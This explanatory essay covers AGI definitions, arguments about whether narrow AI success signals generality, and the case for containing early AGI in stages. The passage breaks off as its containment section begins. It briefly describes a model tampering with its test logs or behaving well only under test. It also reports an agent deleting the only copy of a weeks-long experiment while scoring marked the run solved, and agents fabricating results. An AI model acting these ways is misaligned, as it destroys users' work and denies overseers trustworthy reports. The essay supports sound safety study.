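# From narrow AI to general intelligence: why the step may be harder than it looks, and the case for containing early AGI in stages

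## What narrow AI, general AI and containment mean

Narrow AI is software that is competent only at the kind of task it was built or trained for. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks new to it, although researchers disagree about the exact definition. Writing on AI safety often pairs two claims about AGI. The first is that the step from narrow competence to general intelligence is hard, and that a run of successes at particular tasks is poor evidence that anyone is close to it. The second is that developers should contain early AGI by cutting it off from outside networks and widening its access only in stages. "Early AGI" here means the first systems that might count as general, before their makers know what they can do or what goals they will pursue.

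### Narrow systems, and why language models are an awkward case

Stockfish, a chess program, is a standard example of narrow AI. It looks ahead through possible moves, scores the resulting positions and picks a move, and it plays better than any human. It cannot hold a conversation or explain a move in English, and getting better at chess would not change that. An image classifier is also narrow. It gives each picture a label from a fixed list, so a classifier trained to sort lung scans into "healthy" and "diseased" will give one of those two labels to a photograph of a bicycle.

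A narrow system can be extremely good at its task, so researchers treat skill and breadth separately. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls the depth of a system's ability its performance and the breadth its generality. It puts the chess program Stockfish at the highest level of performance but still classes it as narrow, alongside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

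Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit neither label neatly. Their basic training is a single task, predicting the next word in a passage, and in that respect they resemble a chess engine. Yet people use them to translate letters, summarise contracts and write programs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, offers an explanation in Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this one task acquires a much wider ability. On these grounds, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

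Morris and colleagues agree that generality matters but reply that a system must also perform well. In their view, a model that can attempt mathematics or code but isn't reliably correct is not yet general enough. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the large companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than these models do and would learn better from it. A language model is clearly broader than Stockfish, but its abilities are too uneven, or "jagged" as researchers call them, to meet most definitions of AGI.

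### Three ways of defining AGI

*Levels of AGI* classifies AI systems by whether they are narrow or general and by how well they perform compared with people. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The comparison group for each task includes only people with the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. Morris and colleagues regard "Competent AGI" as the closest match to most earlier definitions of AGI, and in 2023 they placed ChatGPT one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

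Morris and colleagues do not supply a test for the grid. They leave open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass. They do point out that several ordinary tasks that people can do and the system cannot are enough to show that it has not reached a level, whereas showing that it has reached one takes a large and growing collection of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that two columns make generality an all-or-nothing property. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in levels as well.

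A second approach starts from the human mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the yardstick: an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad as that person's and at least as strong. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. Ten broad abilities, among them general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, carry 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, 57%, with nothing at all for long-term memory storage. (Later models are another matter.)

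Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage. It would then have a form of amnesia, starting every assignment without anything it had learned on earlier ones. They also describe workarounds that hide such gaps. For example, a developer can let a model read an enormous amount of text at once. This makes up for some of the missing memory, but it gets expensive and breaks down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

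*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework, proposes testing a system on ten faculties and reporting a separate result for each instead of a single total. Each result would be the share of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms. Everyone in the sample would have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This is an easier comparison than the 2023 grid's, which used skilled adults, so the meaning of a claim that a system has reached "human level" depends on the comparison group.

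The third definition is about work. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because economists already measure pay. Morris and colleagues object that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, describing systems "generally smarter than humans" without mentioning work.

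The three definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a model drafts contracts, writes software and analyses markets better than nearly all professionals and works for days without supervision, but retains nothing from one assignment to the next. If jobs like these make up most valuable work, the model is AGI under OpenAI's charter. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, it can score at most 90%. It is hard to place on the DeepMind grid, because Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality but don't say how long the learning has to last. A model that performs exactly like the median skilled adult on every cognitive task would be "Competent AGI" on the grid but fall well short of the charter's threshold, which Morris and colleagues place nearer to "Virtuoso AGI".

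People disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI when OpenAI launched it in September 2026. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the era of AGI at the launch. On the same day ARC Prize, the foundation behind a puzzle test on which Astra had just set the record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, assuming close supervision, while the AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim. Infobae attributes the disagreement to differing definitions, saying that people who think AGI is here usually mean a system that does well-specified tasks under supervision, while people who deny it mean one that can be trusted to work unsupervised.

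"Superintelligence" also now has more than one meaning. Researchers use it for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use the word instead of "artificial intelligence" and, as Infobae notes, applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term.

### One model, from training to public use

An example helps explain the vocabulary of containment. Suppose a company trains a model called Alder and hopes it will be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. During training, a large cluster of computers adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. As part of this training, Alder practices writing programs, runs them and gets a score, so it is taking actions on a computer long before any customer hears of it.

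The company's engineers run these exercises in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses Alder can reach. A sandbox may keep some connections open. If Alder needs to fetch software libraries from a server, for instance, the engineers may allow that connection and block the rest.

An air gap is stricter than a sandbox. It separates a computer or cluster from every outside network, including the internet and the company's own office network, so staff have to bring data in and take results out by hand. A company can run a sandbox inside an air-gapped cluster, but a sandbox alone is not an air gap. Reports that a company tested a model "in isolation" often leave unclear which it used.

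Containment, the purpose of both measures, means keeping a system from acting on anything outside a boundary set by its developers, and keeping observations of the system trustworthy. If Alder could alter the logs of its own tests, or behaved well only when its inputs looked like a test, its developers would have a false picture of it even though nothing had crossed the boundary.

Under staged containment, Alder would start behind an air gap and get wider access only after passing a review at each stage. The company might first let it work on stored copies of web pages, then give it a filtered connection, then let it use a few live services while people watch. If Alder failed a review, it would stay at its current stage. James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy have written about what such a container would need. A safety cost is the time, money or performance that a developer gives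 up by using a safeguard. In this case, Alder is less useful without live data, and its engineers have to wait for each review.

At some point the company's own staff start using Alder, perhaps to write the code for its successor. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. People outside the company see no sign of it. Such a model may have access to source code, computing clusters and employees' accounts, which is much more than most customers would give it.

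Next comes staged release, in which the company offers the finished model to a few trusted testers, then to paying businesses, then to everyone. People confuse this with staged containment, which also proceeds in steps but expands what Alder itself can reach rather than who can use it. A company could do either without the other. For example, it might give Alder full internet access on the first day but let only twenty people use it. Finally, the company might release Alder with open weights, which means publishing its parameters so that anyone can run and change the model. After that, the company can no longer take access back.

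### Two claims, and the argument that joins them

The claims that generality is hard and that developers should contain early AGI do not imply each other. The first is a forecast about research, and evidence for it would come from tests of how well systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. The second is advice about how to handle a certain kind of system, and evidence for it would come from how well isolation has worked and what its drawbacks are.

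People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether to isolate AI models. An engineer may expect AGI to be fifty years off and still keep every untested model away from the internet because she considers isolation good engineering, much as a chemist opens an unfamiliar compound under a fume hood. A colleague may expect AGI within two years and think isolation useless, because such a capable system would find a way out or because a rival company would skip the precaution and build AGI first. Others think that AGI is near and isolation is urgent, or that AGI is distant and isolating today's models wastes money.

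The claim that AGI is hard to build is in tension with the case for containing it early. If AGI really is decades away, each isolated test that a company runs today sacrifices some safety to protect against a system that does not exist. Confidence that AGI is hard to build is, if anything, a reason to postpone containment.

Uncertainty about how far off general intelligence is connects the two claims. The argument is that success at particular tasks is a poor guide to generality, which is why François Chollet's measure of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. If there is no better guide, developers cannot tell how far off generality is or which model will be the first to have it. They may train that model believing it is another modest improvement, and then test it with the same precautions they used for the previous one. Any safeguard that takes effect only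 after someone declares that AGI has arrived comes too late, because the declaration could only follow the tests, and the system first acts during those tests. Developers should therefore isolate any model that might turn out to be general before they start testing it.

The middle step of this argument has some support. Morris and colleagues observe that people usually associate AGI with capabilities that the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Brockman expects to date the creation of AGI only in hindsight. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying at the Astra launch that in a few years people will probably place it at about this time, and perhaps at this model. The definition also matters, because developers can check a system's abilities behind an air gap, at least in principle, but cannot observe there whether it outperforms people at most paid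 work in the actual economy. A company that relied on the charter's definition might therefore learn that it had built AGI only after letting it out.

This rule is burdensome, though. Since nobody can pick out the decisive model in advance, the company has to apply the safety measures to every new frontier model. A less burdensome rule would base containment on particular dangers rather than generality. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to run sophisticated cyberattacks, or to engineer a pandemic pathogen, could arrive before or after AGI. In 2023 Anthropic, another leading AI company, adopted a policy that ties containment measures to specific dangerous capabilities, modeled on the safety levels in biological laboratories. This is a good argument against making AGI itself the trigger, but a weaker one against isolating models first, because somebody still has to test for dangerous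 capabilities, and Morris and colleagues recommend doing so in a sandbox.

A harder objection is that the first general system may not come as a surprise. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can use their experience with one to anticipate what the next will do, and tighten their precautions as they go. If abilities arrive in jumps, that experience helps much less. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the behaviour of new systems to become harder to predict. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concludes from this that OpenAI should release its systems step by step, rather than isolate them, and learn from how they interact with the world.

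## Why general intelligence may be further off than narrow success suggests, and the reply

How much warning developers get before the first general system depends partly on how far today's models are from being general. Some researchers have argued since the 1960s that general intelligence is further off than it looks, and others have been answering them for nearly as long.

### The monkey and the moon

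Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in 1965, objected that whenever an early program worked, researchers described it as a first step towards a thinking machine. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Calling something a first step assumes that the remaining steps exist and lead in the same direction. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing taller trees would bring the monkey slightly nearer to the moon but could never get it there.

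The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same habit in later decades. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM presented its Watson system as a first step into a new era of computing, and admirers described the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. As early as 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but by the mid-1970s governments were cutting funding for AI. Optimism returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. These failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense without noticing it, and so never put it into the rules. Dreyfus and Mitchell both regard common sense as the obstacle that people overlook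 when they treat narrow successes as first steps toward general intelligence.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, gave an early and somewhat scornful reply in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He singled out Dreyfus's suggestion that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built arms that play it. The failed prediction doesn't refute the general argument, but it does point to a weakness. The argument offers no way to tell early progress that will stall, like a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, from early progress that will continue. Someone watching the first small rockets could have dismissed them with the same comparison.

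Dreyfus gives a good reason to treat success at one task as weak evidence of progress towards AGI, but no reason to treat it as evidence against such progress. To make a stronger argument, a critic has to name an obstacle and explain why the current method will not overcome it. Dreyfus's comparison also suits a chess computer such as Deep Blue better than it suits language models, which have improved at many unrelated tasks at the same time.

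### What is easy, and for whom

Mitchell describes three more fallacies. One is the belief that things people find easy will be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec had explained this pattern in the 1980s. Perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent addition.

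Part of Mitchell's list is out of date. She named carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking along a crowded pavement, but chatbots now hold conversations routinely. Defenders of language models infer that machines can learn a skill from enough examples even if people perform it unconsciously. This may not apply to walking along a crowded pavement, because people have left an enormous written record of conversation but nothing comparable about how they avoid bumping into each other.

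Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers named routines "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the labels. He advised them to call the routine "G0034" instead and see if they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell sees the same problem in the names of tests. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar tests covered very limited versions of the skills in their names, and many let a program score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Yet when programs outscored people on these tests, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

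One answer is to drop the mental vocabulary and look at results. If a model repairs a faulty program and the program then works, nobody has to decide whether the model understood the code. This helps, but results need checking too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, models that carry out a task by taking many actions on a computer. In one run the disk filled up, so the agent cleared the largest directory it could find and destroyed the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The scoring software marked the run as solved, which shows that a label for results can be a wishful mnemonic too.

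The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research on embodied cognition, which closely links the brain's systems for thinking to those for sensing and moving, and traces many abstract concepts to physical experience. She therefore distrusts forecasts that human-level AI will arrive once hardware matches the brain's estimated computing power. She is equally sceptical of stories in which a superintelligent machine ruins the world by pursuing a foolish goal such as making paperclips. She argues that people's goals, emotions and common sense seem to be closely connected, and that nothing in psychology suggests pure rationality could exist without them.

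This is evidence about how human intelligence is put together, and a very different system may not need the same ingredients. Mitchell herself says only that it is "not at all clear" that they can be separated. Language models have learned a wide range of skills without a body, which counts against the strongest version of her claim. Most definitions of AGI also require only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet them and still be very bad at physical tasks such as cooking.

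### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a program's score on a task reveals little about how it would cope with something new, because its developers can raise the score as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. When someone plays chess well, others assume she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used some general ability to learn it. That inference fails for a chess program, since its developers may have written the strategy in by hand or trained it on more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

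Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Simplified, his formula for a system is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The terms have these meanings:

- Skill is the average score that the trained program gets on test situations.
- Value is how much the tester cares about the task. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks that play no part in human life.
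- Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test departs from practice. Take the shortest program that handles every practice case perfectly, together with whatever the system contained at the start. The difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began to learn.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, again relative to the length of the solution. Repeating a lesson adds nothing for a system that has absorbed it, but it does add for one that has not.

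"Length" here means the length of the shortest computer program that does the job.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a small example. A program is given two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, as "false". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have correctly answered "true". The simplest rule that fits past data may therefore discard information needed for new cases.

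Suppose two learners, Birch and Cedar, take up an unfamiliar card game. Both start with priors of 0.1, because they bring only some ability to count and sort. The generalization difficulty is 0.5 for each, and the value is 1. After practice, both choose the right card in 80% of new hands, so they would tie in a ranking by skill. But Birch needed only 10 games, for experience of 0.3, while Cedar needed 200, for experience of 1.5. Cedar's figure can exceed 1 because Cedar needed the same lessons repeatedly. Dividing by priors plus experience gives Birch a result of 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1, and Cedar a result of 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.6, or 0.25. On Chollet's measure, Birch is four times as intelligent and would be more likely to adapt well if the rules changed.

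Built-in knowledge lowers the result even more. Suppose a developer has written most of the winning strategy into a program. The program's priors are 0.9, and it needs experience of only 0.1. Because so little of the solution is missing, its generalization difficulty is 0.05. It also scores 80%, and its result is 0.04.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real model, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that does a job, and companies rarely disclose all their training data. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests rather than as the only correct definition of intelligence. He built one such test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles assume only the kind of knowledge that developmental psychologists believe people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024),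 a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is one manifestation of it.

The measure is also less harsh on language models than it first appears. Vast training data lowers a model's score only where the data is relevant to the task, since Chollet barely penalises irrelevant knowledge. A model trained on the whole internet would score very well if it then mastered an unfamiliar game from a handful of examples. However, it is hard to find a task that is truly unfamiliar to such a model.

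A more practical reply is that skill gained from large amounts of data is still useful. Chollet grants that a task score is the right measure when people want only that specific task done. If a company could train a system to do nearly every job that people do, customers would not care how efficiently the system had learned, and neither would anyone worried about what it could do if it escaped. Chollet's objection still applies where new tasks appear faster than developers can collect data on them.

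### Mistakes over a long task

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that a language model's errors compound as its output gets longer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the argument but sets out its usual form. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a passage of 100 tokens is entirely correct only about 37% of the time, and much longer passages almost never are. Similarly, if an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ.

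| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

Optimists can use this table as easily as pessimists. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula behind the last column. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete a task of ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps with success rate s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a short test, yet it makes the task the model can complete half the time ten times longer. But a 50% success rate is a low standard. A user who needs 99% success can trust the 99.9% model with only about ten steps.

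Both readings assume that a mistake is final. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which gives a formal version of the pessimistic argument, explicitly assumes that later output never undoes an earlier error. But people correct their mistakes. A programmer who gets one line in a hundred wrong runs the program, reads the error message and fixes the line. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Then only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first attempts are no better.

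Arbuzov and colleagues add that mistakes are not equally likely or equally serious everywhere. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only nine tokens in a hundred-token passage carried the 1% risk, the passage would be right 91% of the time. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the terms of their model on a single test, so this calculation shows how much the answer depends on the independence assumption, but doesn't establish the true figure.

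Actual agents repair some of their mistakes, though far fewer than nine in ten. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents went on to solve the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never detected the mistake at all. In the example above, repairing three errors in ten would lift success over 100 steps from 37% to about 50%. (The comparison is rough, because Rahman and colleagues counted rescued runs rather than repaired errors.)

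Whether agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on the feedback their environment gives them. Agents working on software often failed to notice a mistake themselves but recovered because the feedback exposed it. Agents operating a computer more often noticed something was wrong but, without that kind of feedback, stayed stuck. Similarly, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones but still struggled where feedback was unclear. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a widely known finding that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse.

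Independence can also fail in the other direction, with one mistake making the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, told it which word to look up in each turn, and asked it to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model went on to make, and larger models were no better in this respect.

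"Thinking" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have this weakness. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A change in training and more computation per answer thus solved a problem that making models larger had not. The problem may persist in messier work, however. Rahman and colleagues found that after one wrong step, an agent's next step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, although this is partly because some steps built on the first error.

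The pessimistic formula is fairly accurate when a task allows no repair. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of more than 10,000 runs, found that success fell geometrically with length, as pⁿ predicts. The decline was steepest in a cipher exercise where a single misapplied edit spoils everything after it.

Researchers have also looked for signs of repair in how the failure rate changes during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. He abandoned this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the failure rate fell as tasks went on for every model, and fell even more for people. That would be good news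 for long tasks, since an agent that got through the early stages would become steadily less likely to fail.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. Across all tasks, the failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After an hour, almost every surviving run is on an easy task, so the rate has dropped to about 1%, even though it did not fall within any run. Zhao instead tests for changes within a task by having an agent attempt the same task twice. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes at a one-hour task should be as common as one success at a two-hour task. If the double success is more common, failures must become more frequent as the work goes on. Zhao found this pattern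 for five frontier models in METR's older data, the opposite of Ord's reading. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human times, and Zhao warns that those times may not track difficulty closely. It is not yet clear whether agents become more or less reliable during a task.

### Parts that may be missing

LeCun's broader objection, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A person carrying a full tray through a doorway tries out the movement in her head before making it. A language model can write that a tilted tray will spill, but LeCun argues that predicting text is a poor substitute for predicting what objects will do, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He wants systems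 that learn from video and other sensory data, predict the important features of what comes next rather than every detail, and plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. On this view, training a language model on more text with more computing power will not give it a world model.

But if Agüera y Arcas is right about what predicting text requires, a model may already have acquired something like a world model without anyone designing it. Failures on long tasks give LeCun some support. Rahman and colleagues found that the mistakes that start a failure and most often doom the run are errors of reasoning and planning. Invalid actions were more frequent but were mostly consequences of earlier errors. However, the models Sinha and colleagues tested failed to keep running totals even when given a perfect plan, so some of what looks like bad planning may be unreliable execution.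 Larger models and written reasoning both made execution more reliable.

Learning after training may be another missing part. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before release, which is one reason for the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Chollet treats a trained program as a frozen product and attributes intelligence to the process that produced it. The program may have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task, but it doesn't learn new kinds of task. On that account, a released model with fixed parameters would be a product of intelligence, made by its training process and its developers, unless what it picks up from the text it is given counts as learning.

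Memory causes trouble even within a single assignment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs and found that agents fail more often and in different ways as tasks grow longer, with planning errors and forgetting becoming the main bottlenecks. It concludes that better base models alone are unlikely to fix this, and recommends explicit checks on plans and stronger long-range memory. *ASIWorld* (2026) placed agents in a simulated survival world. Most eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, but they overlooked details from much earlier instructions when nothing reminded them. One building project had 37 pieces and took hundreds of gathering and hauling actions. Agents kept to the main work when a counter showed their progress, but tended to miss small final steps without one.

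One reply is that the memory can simply be kept outside the model. An agent can write notes to itself, consult a checklist or search a file of past assignments, none of which requires a new kind of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround. Notes preserve facts better than they preserve skill, and an employee who has spent six months in a job knows more about it than a newcomer could learn from her notes. How much this matters probably depends on whether AI is to do separate assignments or hold a position for years.

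Developers may also be able to train the missing parts instead of inventing them. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in an agent's run, and even the best located it in fewer than a third of runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on human-labelled examples, and it found mistakes more accurately than any of the six. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts by the same agent, success on one test of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. People who believe parts are missing can point out that this took a separate component and human labels, but the component was an ordinary language model with ordinary training.

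### The case that scaling will be enough

Researchers who expect the gap to close soon think critics have focused on the wrong things. The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error), argues that over 70 years the methods that worked best were general ones that could use ever more computation. In chess, researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a system based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

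According to Sutton, building in human knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it holds progress back. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop trying to write them down and instead build only the methods that can discover them. On this view, the critics' list of missing parts repeats an old mistake. A system should learn common sense, planning and a model of the physical world, and a researcher who designs a module for each is like a chess programmer in 1990 writing rules about pawn structure.

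Supporters also point out how much a single method has produced. Mitchell herself credits deep neural networks with the recent advances in speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. Most of those advances used a separate network for each task, but a language model gets its many skills from one network and one basic training task. Chollet's complaint that developers produce skills by supplying training data and built-in knowledge matters somewhat less in practice when training one model produces thousands of them. Larger models also improve in ways that short tests don't show. In Sinha and colleagues' exercise, small models did single steps almost perfectly, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

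Researchers have also overcome obstacles that critics named, such as ping-pong and conversation. ARC is a more serious case, because Chollet designed it to resist skill gained through built-in knowledge or extensive training, and GPT-6 Astra now holds the record on a later test from the same family. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how, each time a computer managed something new, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the critics were often right, because the intelligence belonged to the people who wrote the program. This answer works well for a chess engine, but is harder to apply to a system whose developers did not foresee many of its abilities.

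The record is less one-sided than supporters suggest, because optimists' predictions have also failed. Simon's twenty-year deadline passed in 1980. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, but Mitchell reported in 2021 that this had not happened. A list of obstacles that AI has overcome shows that particular predictions of failure are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the remaining obstacles are of the same kind.

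Sutton's essay praises search and learning in general and doesn't endorse language models in particular. It ends by calling for agents that "can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing arguably contains much of what people have discovered. LeCun's proposal, which relies on learning from sensory data, fits the bitter lesson at least as well as language models do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which general method to scale.

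The last part of the optimistic case is that AI will speed up the research. Rahman and colleagues note that coding agents already write a large fraction of production code and that AI systems can run some scientific studies from hypothesis to result. If human researchers would need 20 years to find the missing parts, and AI made all of that research four times faster, finding them would take five years. The need for several more breakthroughs would then be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

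This depends heavily on AI speeding up "the whole" of the work. If it speeds up only half, the other half still takes ten years, no matter how large the speedup. Agents do best at the coding half, because a program that fails usually produces an error message. They get much weaker feedback when choosing a promising question or recognising a misleading result, and they correct their mistakes least when feedback is weak. Rahman and colleagues also recorded agents fabricating a result instead of computing it, which in research could waste more time than it saves.

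### Where the two sides expect different results

The disagreement can be partly tested by measuring how much new data models need to learn a new skill. If Chollet is right about current methods, models will keep needing a great deal of data for each kind of task their training did not cover, and about as much for each new skill as for the last. If broad training produces general ability, the number of examples needed should fall with every generation of models. The test only works if its designers keep the tasks secret, because developers can train on anything published and can easily produce similar puzzles in bulk.

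Long tasks with poor feedback offer another good test of the two views. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents never noticed 38.5% of their first mistakes. Supporters of scaling should expect that share to fall steadily as models improve, even with the same surrounding software and no error messages. Those who think a part is missing should expect it to fall mainly where the environment reveals the mistake or someone adds a separate checker. Zhao suggests a cleaner experiment on reliability, in which agents repeatedly attempt the same task at several lengths. This would show whether failures become more frequent as a job goes on, which the existing data cannot show.

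The two sides can easily interpret the same progress on memory and physical understanding differently. If next year's models carry skills over from one month to the next, one side will say that scaling worked and the other that somebody finally added the missing part. Written reasoning is already ambiguous in this way, since it took a new kind of training but also consisted of more learning and more computation. The prediction is useful only if people specify beforehand what counts as the same method. LeCun's fairly specific version is that a system trained mainly on text, however large it gets, should keep failing at tasks that require it to foresee the physical results of its own actions.

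The effect of AI on AI research should show up in the timing of advances. Both sides expect agents to write more and more code, so the amount of code can't show which side is right. Optimists predict that gains on unfamiliar tasks will come faster as agents take over more of the research. If agents write nearly all the code and those gains still come at the old pace, then something other than writing code was limiting progress.

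## The case for isolating early general AI and widening its access in stages

Developers have to choose precautions for their next model before anyone can say how general it will be. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treat that uncertainty as a reason to isolate a new system first. They thought AGI might still be many decades away, but their argument is about how to test an unfamiliar system, so it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

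### A test that may itself be unsafe

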